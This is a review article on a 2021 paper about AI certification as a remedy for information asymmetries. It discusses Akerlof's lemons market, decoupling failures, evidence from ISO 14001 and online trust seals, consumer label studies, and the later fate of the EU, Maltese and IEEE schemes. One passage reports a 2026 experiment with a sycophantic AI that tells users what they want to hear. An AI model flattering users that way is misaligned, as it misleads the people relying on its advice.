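# Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett and Baum on AI certification and information asymmetries

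## The 2021 paper and the problem it addresses

In *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett and Baum ask how people outside an AI company can know whether it keeps to its own ethical standards. By 2020, companies, governments and professional bodies had published so many ethical AI principles that researchers were writing surveys of them. Other researchers had begun to study how organisations might put them into practice. None of this gave outsiders much of a way to check whether a company followed its principles. For example, someone who uses an app for loan advice can read the developer's pledge of fairness, but has little way to find out whether the app gives women worse advice than men.

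Cihon et al. propose certification, a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. Somebody examines the developer or its system, and outsiders learn the result. This gives the developer a reason to behave better, since it gets credit for meeting the criteria and risks exposure if it fails. Such certificates are common elsewhere. The EnergyStar label marks energy-efficient appliances in the United States, and companies in global supply chains use ISO 9001 certificates to show that they manage quality systematically.

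In 2021 Peter Cihon worked at GitHub, the software-hosting company, and Moritz Kleinaltenkamp worked at the Centre for Digital Governance of the Hertie School, a university in Berlin. Jonas Schuett was at the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, and was writing a doctorate in law at Goethe University Frankfurt. Seth Baum directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. According to *AI Certification*, GCRI's own account of the work, the paper is part of a collection that Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant edited for an Arizona State University project on "soft law", meaning rules that are not legally binding. Soft law includes recommended best practices, ethics committees that advise companies, and scorecards that campaign groups publish about companies. It is attractive for a fast-moving technology because people can set it up and revise it fairly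 easily, and it can be a step towards binding law.

Certification only partly belongs under that heading. Many schemes are voluntary, but the CE mark is compulsory for various products sold in the European Union, and Cihon et al. intend their analysis to cover both kinds. They presented the work at the project's workshop in October 2020. The preprint is dated 2 May 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* published the article in its December 2021 issue.

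### Information asymmetry

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows more about quality than the other. The classic analysis is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes used cars as its example. People who buy a new car do not know whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but they find out by driving it. The next buyer cannot tell a good used car from a lemon, so both must sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons. Where there are many grades of quality, the best cars can leave the market first, which lowers average quality and so the price buyers offer. The next-best cars then leave, and eventually all trade may stop.

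Akerlof gave an example in which the market collapses completely. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every sale could leave both sides better off, yet no cars are sold. At any price, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that price. If quality is evenly spread, the average car on offer is worth at most half the price to its owner and at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so buyers refuse. Akerlof said he chose the example for clarity, and he did not claim that real car markets vanish. His broader point was that dishonest sellers not only take money from the people they cheat but also drive out honest business.

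Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and barbers. He also included certification, since employers can learn things from a school diploma or a doctorate that they might not learn in an interview. He added that the certifying institution must be credible, because where employers distrust a school's grades, its pupils gain little from earning good ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of the economics prize that year, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to its field.

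Cihon and colleagues use Akerlof's article fairly narrowly, to support the claim that better-informed suppliers can extract money from others without adding value. They then divide the outsider's difficulty into two problems. The selection problem is choosing a good supplier, as when a consumer compares five loan apps that all promise fairness. The monitoring problem comes after the choice, when the consumer wants to know whether the chosen app still protects personal data as its maker agreed. They think both problems are acute in AI because the systems are often complex and opaque, and users usually lack the data and expertise to understand them.

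Akerlof's used-car seller knows what the car is like, but the developer of an AI system may not know how good the system is. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, describe how a developer can easily overstate a model's accuracy by measuring it on the data the model learned from instead of on new data. Such errors are often hard to detect afterwards. They write that some initial distrust of machine-learning products may be justified because their makers may lack competence. When neither the developer nor the buyer knows how good a system is, an assessor has to find out. That makes certification more useful than Akerlof's lemons example implies, but also harder to carry out. Cihon and colleagues concede that methods for checking fairness, explainability, safety and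 security were still under development when they wrote.

### Who does what in a certification scheme

The paper's terms are easiest to learn from its own example, which the loan app fits well. A company develops an AI system and wants a certificate for it. The company is the *applicant*, and the system is the *object* of certification. A government agency, the *certifier*, issues the certificate. An independent consultancy, the *assessor*, examines the system on the agency's behalf. Consumers, who will use the certificate when they decide what to buy, are the *audience*.

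Real schemes combine these roles in different ways. The agency could also do the assessment, making it both certifier and assessor. An engineer who takes an exam in AI ethics is both applicant and object. The audience may be a regulator. If the company certifies its own system, it has an obvious conflict of interest, which audits and liability law can sometimes reduce. The assessment can range from a reading of the application papers to a full audit of the system, so people can tell little from the word "certified" alone about how thorough it was.

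Shoppers can see some qualities before they buy and discover others through use, so they hardly need a certifier for these. Cihon and colleagues concentrate on two kinds that are harder to check. *Credence attributes* are qualities that outsiders can detect only by repeated observation or at great cost. Bias is an example. If the loan app steers a woman towards an expensive loan, she cannot tell from her own case whether it treats women worse, but an organisation with the results of ten thousand users could. *Potemkin attributes*, named after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, are qualities that outsiders cannot detect without inside information. For example, users cannot tell from using the app whether the company tested it for six months before release or for an afternoon.

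The second term comes from German research on consumer markets. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003), in *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (roughly, "On the credibility of certification systems"), trace it to a 1991 article by M. Tietzel and M. Weber and apply it to food. A laboratory can find pesticide residues in a carrot, so the absence of residues is a credence attribute, but a laboratory often cannot establish where a product came from or how a farmer treated animals.

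Jahn and colleagues argue that a firm that falsely claims a credence attribute takes a risk, because a competitor, a consumer group or the state may expose the claim and ruin the reputation the firm has paid to build through advertising. Customers therefore have some reason to believe such claims. A false claim about a Potemkin attribute carries almost no such risk, so an honest firm cannot prove its honesty on its own, and the market can fail in the way Akerlof described. By this reasoning, the case for an outside inspector with access to the firm is strongest for claims about how a developer built and tested its system.

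The boundary between credence and Potemkin attributes is less firm in AI than in food. Cihon and colleagues put security on both sides. Their text counts safety and security against rare or diverse threats among the credence attributes, while their summary table gives a system's security as an example of a Potemkin attribute. Both can be right, because the classification depends partly on what the developer permits. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a system's security only if they may attack it as often as they like.

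Jahn and colleagues also warn that, under any certification scheme, consumers cannot judge a label's criteria or how carefully they were checked, which makes the label itself a Potemkin good. Consumers must therefore judge the certifier instead of the product, and certification helps only if the certifier has earned a reputation that the developer lacks.

### Two ways to fail, and ethics washing

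Two kinds of failure follow, which Cihon and colleagues name using terms from research on organisations. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, an object that fails the criteria receives a certificate (a false positive), or one that meets them does not (a false negative). In *means-ends decoupling*, the object meets the criteria, but meeting them does not advance the programme's purpose. Germany's nitrofen scandal, which Jahn and colleagues mention, is an example of the first. Organic grain was heavily polluted by storage in a pesticide-contaminated warehouse, and the certifying company did not notice. The loan app would be an example of the second if it passed a test for equal treatment of men and women but steered both towards loans they could not afford.

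The paper's main AI example of symbol-substance decoupling is "ethics washing", the practice of announcing ethical goals for the sake of reputation without acting on them. Critics were already using the phrase in 2019, when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger put it in the title of a newspaper article about the European Union's AI guidelines. A company that merely publishes principles has not certified anything, so the example fits the definition of decoupling only loosely. It fits the lemons problem much better, because outsiders cannot tell sincere pledges from empty ones and praise both equally. A company that spends money on keeping its word therefore gains no advantage over one that does not. Cihon et al. suggest that an accurate certification regime could reduce ethics washing. A lax scheme would give empty pledges official approval.

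### Was it the first study of AI certification?

Its authors claimed that the article was the first study of AI certification when they publicised it, but they did not make this claim in the article itself. GCRI described it as "what we believe to be the first-ever research study" of the subject. That August, Schuett (2021) repeated the claim without "what we believe to be" in *AI Certification*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

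Taken broadly, the claim is wrong. Five years earlier, Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) had proposed an American statute creating an agency to certify AI systems as safe. A company that wanted a certificate would first run its own safety tests under the agency's rules. It would then submit the complete source code, a description of the test environments, the results, and anything else relevant to safety, and the agency would run its own tests. The agency could limit a certificate to particular settings, and new versions of a certified system would go through a shorter review.

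Scherer's agency would have no power to ban uncertified systems, so the pressure to apply for certification would come from liability law. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove that someone had been negligent in designing, making or operating it. If the system had no certificate, its makers and sellers would be liable whether or not they had been negligent, and a victim could recover the full damages from any one of them. Courts would decide whether the version that caused the harm was the one the agency had approved.

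Scherer's proposal contains both parts of the later argument. He noted that outside observers may be unable to detect harmful features of an AI system, and he designed the liability rules to give developers a reason to build safer systems. Cihon and colleagues cite his article only for the point that liability law can strengthen voluntary programmes.

Cihon and colleagues do not cite three earlier reports from Germany and Austria. In one, *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Cremers, Englander and colleagues laid the groundwork for a certification system at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The institute's press release for the report, *Building trust in artificial intelligence*, is dated 2 July 2019. They observe that large quantities of data and complex models make it difficult for users to check whether an application has the features its supplier promised. Economists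 call this problem information asymmetry, though they do not use that term. They also define six areas for inspectors to examine: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security, and reliability.

In November 2020 a German expert platform followed with *Certification of AI systems*, a white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and others. It covers when a system needs a certificate, which criteria should be compulsory, and whether to certify the product alone or the development process as well. The audit catalogue by Winter and colleagues appeared on 17 March 2021, about six weeks before the preprint. It was the most technically detailed, but it applied only to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

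Cihon and colleagues used management research on older schemes such as ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, to ask when companies change what they do and when they merely collect the certificate. Scherer had asked which public institution should judge AI systems, and the German and Austrian groups had asked what an inspector should check. Cihon and colleagues also compared seven existing or proposed AI programmes, sorted them into four categories and graded each category on how feasible it was and how well it avoided the two kinds of decoupling. The grades were their own judgements, based on public documents, three interviews and the management literature. Heesen and colleagues had already pointed to several certification initiatives as starting points for a German system, but did not grade them.

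## The argument for certification, and the studies that test it

When customers can rely on a certificate, they buy from the AI developers that hold it or pay them more, and developers change their practices to get certified. Cihon and colleagues expect customer demand to be enough of an incentive in some markets, such as those where corporate buyers care about ethics. Elsewhere, governments can add incentives through tax credits or liability law, or make certification compulsory. Cihon and colleagues report that compulsory programmes achieve higher compliance, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective.

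### How accurate must a certificate be?

The paper contains no numerical model, but an invented market can illustrate how much depends on accuracy. Suppose half of AI tools are sound. A sound tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while an unsound one is worth 40 and costs 30. Buyers who cannot tell them apart pay the average value, 70. That is less than a sound tool costs to make, so its makers leave the market, like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's example.

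Now a certifier offers a certificate for a fee of 2, and every maker applies. The certifier passes 90% of the sound tools. The outcome depends on how many unsound tools it also passes.

| | Certifier passes 10% of unsound tools | Certifier passes 60% of unsound tools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of certified tools that are sound | 90% | 60% |
| Price of a certified tool | 94 | 76 |
| Price of an uncertified tool | 46 | 52 |
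| What a maker of sound tools expects, after the fee | about 87 | about 72 |
| Makers of sound tools (cost 80) | stay | leave |

The lax certificate fails even though a certified tool is still more likely to be sound than an uncertified one.

Even the stricter certificate would not give anyone enough reason to start making sound tools. A maker of unsound tools expects about 49 after the fee. Switching to sound tools would raise that to 87, a gain of 38, but would add 50 to the maker's costs. Switching would be profitable only if the certifier judged about 96% of each kind of tool correctly. A certificate can therefore be accurate enough to keep good developers in the market without being accurate enough to make the others improve.

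### Conditions for accuracy and for real change

Cihon and colleagues take two conditions for accurate certification from management research. Assessors should continuously examine what they certify, because the result of a single inspection goes out of date. They should also be qualified, independent and able to gather their own evidence, because an applicant that supplies all the documents can mislead them.

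Certification also depends on the applicant's motives. If assessment is a heavy burden, developers who would pass may not bother to apply. Failing should seriously harm a developer's reputation or business, and the programme may have to teach customers to penalise those who fail. Programmes should also require applicants to build the values behind the criteria into their identity and strategy, which makes them more likely to adopt the criteria in substance. Even so, good design does not guarantee full compliance. Some companies disagree internally about whether the criteria matter, and some studies have found that firms with higher revenues comply more fully because they can afford to.

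In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) provide direct evidence that the consequences of failing to comply matter. They studied firms in China that already held certificates to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The certificate alone did not secure compliance, because firms chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected.

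The conditions also conflict. An assessor who returns often and collects new evidence each time is more accurate but places a greater burden on developers, especially small ones. Cihon and colleagues list both requirements without saying how to balance them.

### When the criteria themselves are wrong

Means-ends decoupling occurs when a certification programme's criteria do not serve its purpose. Cihon and colleagues, following the management scholar Frank Wijen, attribute it to designers who misunderstand what causes the problem they are trying to solve. The paper describes three mistakes that can result.

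One mistake is to apply uniform rules to differing circumstances. A programme might require developers to use a particular dataset because it represents demographic groups well, which then holds them back when a better dataset appears. A second mistake is to cause harm that the criteria do not cover. For example, an AI system may need more computing power to meet a performance standard, and so use more energy. Researchers call this the "waterbed effect", because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. The third mistake is to prescribe a rigid set of actions, which prevents applicants from finding a better solution in a particular case. The suggested remedy for this is to rely less on rules and more on changing the applicant's internal culture.

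It is much easier for an assessor to check whether a company used a named dataset than whether it has a conscientious culture. Criteria that leave room for judgement may serve a certification programme's purpose better, but they make false positives harder to avoid.

### What ISO 14001 certificates revealed about factories

Cihon and colleagues write that "a robust body of research" supports the claim that well-designed certification programmes can both describe companies accurately and change how those companies behave. Their main evidence concerns ISO 14001, a standard that requires an organisation to set environmental objectives, train staff, assign responsibilities and audit itself, but sets no limit on pollution.

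In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) examined 7,899 American manufacturing plants, about 7% of which eventually obtained the certificate. They used government data from 1995 to 2001 to compare each plant's waste, weighted by toxicity, with the amount expected for its size and industry. They counted a plant as having a working environmental management system if it reported production changes that came from sources such as internal pollution audits or a formal scheme for employee suggestions.

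Plants were more likely to seek certification when their probable buyers were far away or abroad. This fits the theory, since distant buyers find it hardest to inspect a plant themselves. Certified plants were also more likely to have a working management system, and plants with such a system tended to improve the following year, so buyers could learn something accurate about a plant from its certificate.

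Cihon and colleagues report the last two correlations correctly but omit two less encouraging results. Certified plants performed about 0.18 standard deviations worse than others in their industry, and King and colleagues found no significant evidence that certification itself led to improvement. They warn against treating this last result as proof of no effect. The estimated gain from certification was 0.06 standard deviations, not far below the 0.08 for having a management system, but it was less precise. The researchers counted only results significant at the 1% level because their sample was so large, and most certified plants had held the certificate for only a short time.

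Some of ISO 14001's drafters had told the US Congress that the standard would single out companies with excellent environmental records. The economist Michael Spence had shown in 1973 how a certificate can do this. A college diploma can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, as long as earning it takes them less effort than it takes others and the extra pay is worth the effort only to them. ISO 14001 did not work this way, because dirtier plants had more need of a management system and perhaps more need to show buyers that they were trying. King and colleagues conclude that the more a standard's practices help weak performers, the less likely its certificate is to identify strong ones.

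In many other schemes the better firms apply, so certified firms look better even if certification has changed nothing. This need not matter to a customer choosing a loan app, who only needs certificates to correlate reliably with fairness. But a government that wants developers to become fairer has to know what the same developers would have done without the scheme.

King and colleagues compared each plant with its own past, which brought them closer to an answer because it removes lasting differences between plants. It doesn't remove the effect of, say, a new manager who both cleans up a plant and gets it certified. They also note that many organisations had adopted their management systems before ISO 14001 existed, and that the certificate later let them take credit. The study is therefore much better evidence that certification informs outsiders than that it changes behaviour.

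Cihon and colleagues say similar evidence exists for the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, and cite Rao, Ragu-Nathan and Solis (1997) and Lakhal (2014). They also cite Lakhal for the point that a single applicant may adopt some parts of a standard in earnest and others only for show.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), whom Cihon et al. do not cite, measured how well facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate had implemented the standard. Only those that had implemented it well had better environmental performance than comparable uncertified facilities. Certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones. A buyer who saw only the certificate could not tell which facilities had implemented the standard well.

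### Online trust seals

In the early years of online shopping, websites displayed seals to assure visitors that they handled personal data responsibly. These seals are a closer parallel to AI labels than factory standards, because they were aimed at ordinary consumers and concerned the hidden conduct of software companies. Edelman (2009) tested two, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. Cihon and colleagues do not discuss this study.

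Edelman first derived the condition under which a seal should raise a rational visitor's confidence:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

Trustworthy sites must receive the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. This condition is easy to meet. Even the lax certificate in the invented market meets it, since 90% of trustworthy sites and 60% of untrustworthy ones receive the seal.

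Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without it. He looked up ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. By these ratings, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms.

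TRUSTe met few of the conditions that Cihon and colleagues later set out. It relied mainly on statements from applicants, who also paid its fees. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none required a member to change anything. Quality also seems to have declined as membership grew. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006. (The 5.4% figure is higher because it covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit while users were slow to notice the decline.

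TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both accounts could be true, since a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. SiteAdvisor also did not test sites against TRUSTe's criteria, which dealt with privacy and did not limit how much email a site could send. A site could honestly meet them and still send its users excessive email, so part of the failure was means-ends decoupling.

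The scheme also failed to keep its assessments up to date. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 as part of a settlement.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few cases, its advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Its detailed checks also slowed it down and left it with a backlog of applications. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants. Edelman doubted that it could have grown to cover much of the web.

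### Do people respond to AI labels?

Certification can reward developers only if its audience pays attention to it. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated how much they would trust the AI in each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services and rated the same two uses again, supposing the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. The study had no comparison group that rated the uses twice without seeing a label, so part of the rise may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

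The researchers also interviewed 12 people about the label. Only two felt that the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected from its name. Some wanted figures for the system's accuracy and thought a label without them could lead to "blind trust".

Other results are less favourable. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. This fits Jahn and colleagues' warning that consumers have to judge the certifier because they cannot judge the product. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, found that consumers approved of non-profit certifiers more than for-profit ones, and of government most. TRUSTe's history shows how a certifier might exploit such a preference. It became a for-profit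 company in 2008, and the FTC charged that it then failed to make its clients stop describing it as a non-profit.

People may also respond differently to labels depending on how much they already trust a system. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews earlier work suggesting that labels stop raising trust once a system is trustworthy beyond a certain point. That would be consistent with the larger rise Scharowski and colleagues found for high-stakes uses, where trust started lower.

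People's stated trust may not predict their behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that told users what they wanted to hear. Labels that disclosed this, or described its effects, slightly lowered people's stated trust in the system but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Certificates might work differently from warnings. But if the same holds for them, a survey finding of higher trust may be weak evidence that certified developers will win more business.

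These studies measure whether labels change trust, not whether the trust is deserved. Scharowski and colleagues described hypothetical systems, so there was no actual quality to check. A nine-point rise in trust helps people if the label is accurate, but leads them towards worse products if it is as unreliable as TRUSTe's seal. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) comes closer to testing the economic argument, because it used a simulated market in which the researchers controlled how many AI systems were of low quality. Hidden quality reduced adoption, and even partial disclosure could help people choose better. But this disclosure was truthful by design, whereas a real certifier first has to find out how good a system is.

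### Objections from sustainability certification

Kira Matus and Michael Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, look for lessons in sustainability schemes, which have long certified qualities that nobody can see in the finished product. Such qualities can depend on a long supply chain, which makes them harder to certify. The maker of a loan app, for example, may use data, models and software from several other companies, so an assessor who examines only the maker can miss the source of a problem. People also disagree about what a standard should require, and a technical list of criteria can hide the choice made between their views.

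Cihon and colleagues anticipate both difficulties but do not resolve them. They hope that methods for documenting supply chains in other fields will help assessors. They acknowledge that certification is harder when an AI system is a small, inseparable part of a larger product, but do not say who should be responsible for that part. They also accept that choosing a programme's goals is an ethical question and that a programme "cannot please everyone". They advise designers to consult a wide range of stakeholders and reconcile their views, but do not say who should decide when the views cannot be reconciled.

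## The seven programmes surveyed in the paper, and their record since

Cihon and colleagues also looked for certification programmes in AI itself, because factories and shopping websites give only indirect evidence of how AI certificates might work. They chose seven, which they thought largely represented the variety on offer, after searching the web and social media, asking colleagues, following up references and drawing on what they already knew. They read the public documents about each programme and filled some gaps with three interviews. They also named a few others in a footnote, such as a professional certificate from the training company CertNexus, but did not rate them. The German project at Fraunhofer IAIS does not appear.

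Of the seven programmes, only Elements of AI had certified anybody at the time of the paper. It is a free online course from Finland that gives a certificate to people who complete it. The European Commission and Australia's Chief Scientist had published proposals, while IEEE (the engineers' professional association) and a group of Danish organisations were still developing their schemes. Malta's scheme was open but had no applicants, and a course at Queen's University in Canada had not yet run. The paper's ratings are therefore mostly predictions, based on comparing each programme's design with management research on older schemes.

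The table gives their ratings of the four categories. "Coupling" is the opposite of decoupling, so a high rating means a programme is likely to avoid that kind of failure.

| Type of certification | Feasibility | Symbol-substance coupling | Means-ends coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, by their own developers (European Commission, low-risk) | High: needs little from anyone else | Low: conflict of interest and weak checks | Medium: developers document their work and think about its ethics |
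| AI systems, by third parties (European Commission, IEEE, Malta, Australia) | Medium: systems are well defined but new to assessors | High in the table, medium in the text: outsiders can check claims, but may do it badly | Medium: assessors should consider each system's context, which is difficult |
| Individuals, by third parties (Queen's, Elements of AI) | Medium: knowledge is easier to test than moral character | Low: knowledge goes out of date | Low: certified people may still do poor work |
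| Organisations, by third parties (Australia, Denmark) | Medium: experience from corporate governance helps, but AI needs additions | High: audits are an established method | Medium: encourages broad thinking, but criteria may not fit each organisation |

The preprint gives two conflicting ratings for how accurately third parties would certify AI systems, "high" in the table and "medium" in the text. Certifying organisations comes out ahead of certifying systems if the rating is "medium", but the two receive identical grades on all three points if it is "high". The reasons in the text support "medium", since Cihon and colleagues say that assessment and enforcement can both fall short in practice.

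None of the three grades covers demand. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that voluntary programmes usually depend on demand. Malta's programme has had trouble attracting applicants.

### Europe chose self-assessment for most high-risk uses

The European Commission's white paper of February 2020 was potentially the most important of the seven, because companies outside Europe often follow European rules. Cihon and colleagues read it as proposing two programmes. Developers of low-risk systems could choose to certify their own systems, with penalties for false claims. Certification would be compulsory for high-risk systems, and the assessment would be done by independent "notified bodies", which already assess products such as medical devices for the CE mark. Cihon and colleagues warned that these bodies lacked the expertise and staff to assess AI.

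The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, on 21 April 2021, eleven days before the date on the preprint. By August, Schuett was calling the white paper entry outdated. The final Act of 2024 requires much less outside assessment than Cihon and colleagues had expected. Its Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use. According to the European Commission's online page *Article 43*, developers in seven of these areas follow an "internal control" procedure that involves no notified body. The seven include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. If the loan app scores people's creditworthiness, its developer would assess it alone.

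Under internal control, the developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then reviews its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system does too. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

The eighth area is biometric systems, such as face recognition. A notified body must assess these unless the developer has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products already covered by their own safety laws goes through the usual procedure for those products, which often includes an outside assessment.

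Most areas of high-risk use have therefore ended up in the category whose certificates are least accurate by the paper's ratings. Cihon and colleagues allowed that strong penalties could make self-certification more honest, and the Act lets national authorities inspect systems and fine developers. But they doubted that penalties after the event were enough for high-risk systems, where the first failure might be a catastrophe. The Commission explained in 2021 that expertise in auditing AI was only just building up. Cihon and colleagues had pointed out the same shortage, but the Commission responded by limiting the assessors' role.

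The EU has postponed the arrangement, so nobody can yet say how well it works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems. The rules for the eight areas now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

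A developer that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so a developer assessing its own system has to work out for itself what many of the Act's general requirements mean in practice.

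### Malta and IEEE certify AI systems

Malta's government opened a more demanding voluntary programme in summer 2020, after a public consultation on the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI ITA Guidelines* (2019). ("ITA" stands for "innovative technology arrangement", Malta's term for technology the authority could certify.) An applicant had to describe how it developed and maintained its system, how the company was governed and who was responsible for the system. In most cases it also had to add two pieces of software, a "harness" to control what happened when the system failed in specified ways and a "forensic node" to store a log of the system's activity on equipment in Malta. The authority reviewed the application and an accredited auditor then confirmed it. Each certificate would cover one system for one use.

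Cihon and colleagues thought the programme was highly feasible because a specialised regulator ran it, and that its focus on the company, the responsible person and the specific use would help the criteria serve their purpose. These points concern the supply of certificates, but the expected demand from government departments, businesses and consumers had not appeared.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's programme probably never certified an AI system. The authority's *Annual Report 2022* describes plans for a new framework that would extend its work "beyond certification for DLT solutions" (distributed ledger technology, such as blockchain). This wording suggests that the authority was not yet certifying AI. Under the new framework, the owner of a technology would choose a level of assessment and the types of control to be examined. This would address the paper's criticism that certification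 programmes treat very different systems alike. But two certificates from the authority could then mean quite different things, so buyers would have to read the details.

A successor, the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework, is now in use. It works alongside a "sandbox", in which companies develop and test new technology with guidance from the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. According to the authority's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, the sandbox had ten active applications that year. Two participants were continuing from earlier years, three completed their programmes, and five were new candidates. Of the new candidates, the authority admitted two and was still reviewing two at the end of the year, and one withdrew. The sandbox is open to other technologies as well as AI, so even these small numbers overstate the demand for AI certificates.

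At least one AI project has completed the process. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026), dated 16 April, recognises a "Smart Utilities" AI pilot at Malta's environment and energy ministry. The level 1 assessment covered data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures, and alignment with Malta's ethical AI framework. Accuracy is not on that list, so households can learn little from the mark about whether the system gets their utility data right. The authority decided that any problems were minor or non-critical. The mark lasts for one year and is not a licence to operate. The ministry must display a link to it on its website.

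The assessor's independence is also open to question. In 2022 the authority helped launch a €4 million programme of six public AI pilots, one of them for energy utilities, and its staff monitored their progress. Smart Utilities is probably that pilot, in which case the authority was certifying a project from a programme it had managed. The sandbox also uses "technical experts", who assess participants and also guide them towards their milestones. An expert who has advised a project for months has some stake in its success, though the advice may well help the developer build a better system.

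In 2025, Malta gave the authority a compulsory scheme to run by making it the country's lead regulator under the AI Act, responsible for overseeing the bodies that assess AI systems.

IEEE's programme has also opened, under the name CertifAIEd. It certifies people as well as products, and its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. When Cihon and colleagues wrote, IEEE had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications. It has since settled on an independent review. The applicant submits a "Case for Ethics", a document explaining how its product meets the criteria. An IEEE-authorised certifier reviews this and related material, writes an assessment report and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and adds the product to a registry. The City of Vienna has had one of its AI programs certified this way.

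This clearly improves on the checklist the paper described. Its value still depends largely on how far certifiers look beyond the applicant's account, since the management research found that assessors need evidence of their own.

### Certificates for people

The course at Queen's University, which IEEE helped set up, was a two-day programme for executives on ethical design, trust and Canadian regulation. Cihon and colleagues doubted that anyone could learn much of substance in two days.

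Elements of AI has been far more popular than any of the other programmes. More than 500,000 people had signed up by the time of the paper, and the total has since passed a million. To earn a certificate, a student must complete 90% of the exercises and score at least half marks on those attempted.

The low rating for means-ends coupling is a little unfair to this course. The rating is based on whether certified people will go on to do good work on AI, but Elements of AI aims to teach citizens the basics, and Cihon et al. acknowledge that professional training is not the aim. They also suggest in their conclusion that such courses could help customers tell good AI certificates from bad ones. That would make the course useful to the people certification is meant to inform, regardless of what its certificate shows about the holder.

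The low ratings are more relevant to people who assess AI for a living. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in Britain's market for AI assurance, services that measure and report how trustworthy AI systems are. The market was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent assessors made up a fairly small part of it. To improve the quality of their work, the government decided to start with the profession, planning a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could later become the basis for certifying or registering individual assessors.

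The British government plans to certify individual assessors so that other certificates become more accurate. Cihon and colleagues rated the certification of individuals lowest, and their objections apply to assessors too, since knowledge of testing methods can go out of date within a year or two and no exam can measure integrity. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests continuing education of the kind lawyers sometimes have to complete. But the low rating was a judgement about whether a certified person would make AI better, and the paper also says that accurate certification needs qualified assessors. Certifying individuals could therefore be a sensible way to decide who may inspect a loan app, even if it is a poor way to inform the app's users.

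### Organisations, and the missing certificate for processes

Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed the "Turing Certificate" in 2018. It would have covered both companies and their low-risk AI systems, and independent auditors would have checked each. Cihon and colleagues liked this combination, but they found no public discussion of the idea after 2019, and nobody had written the criteria. The certificate had not been adopted when Finkel left office at the end of 2020.

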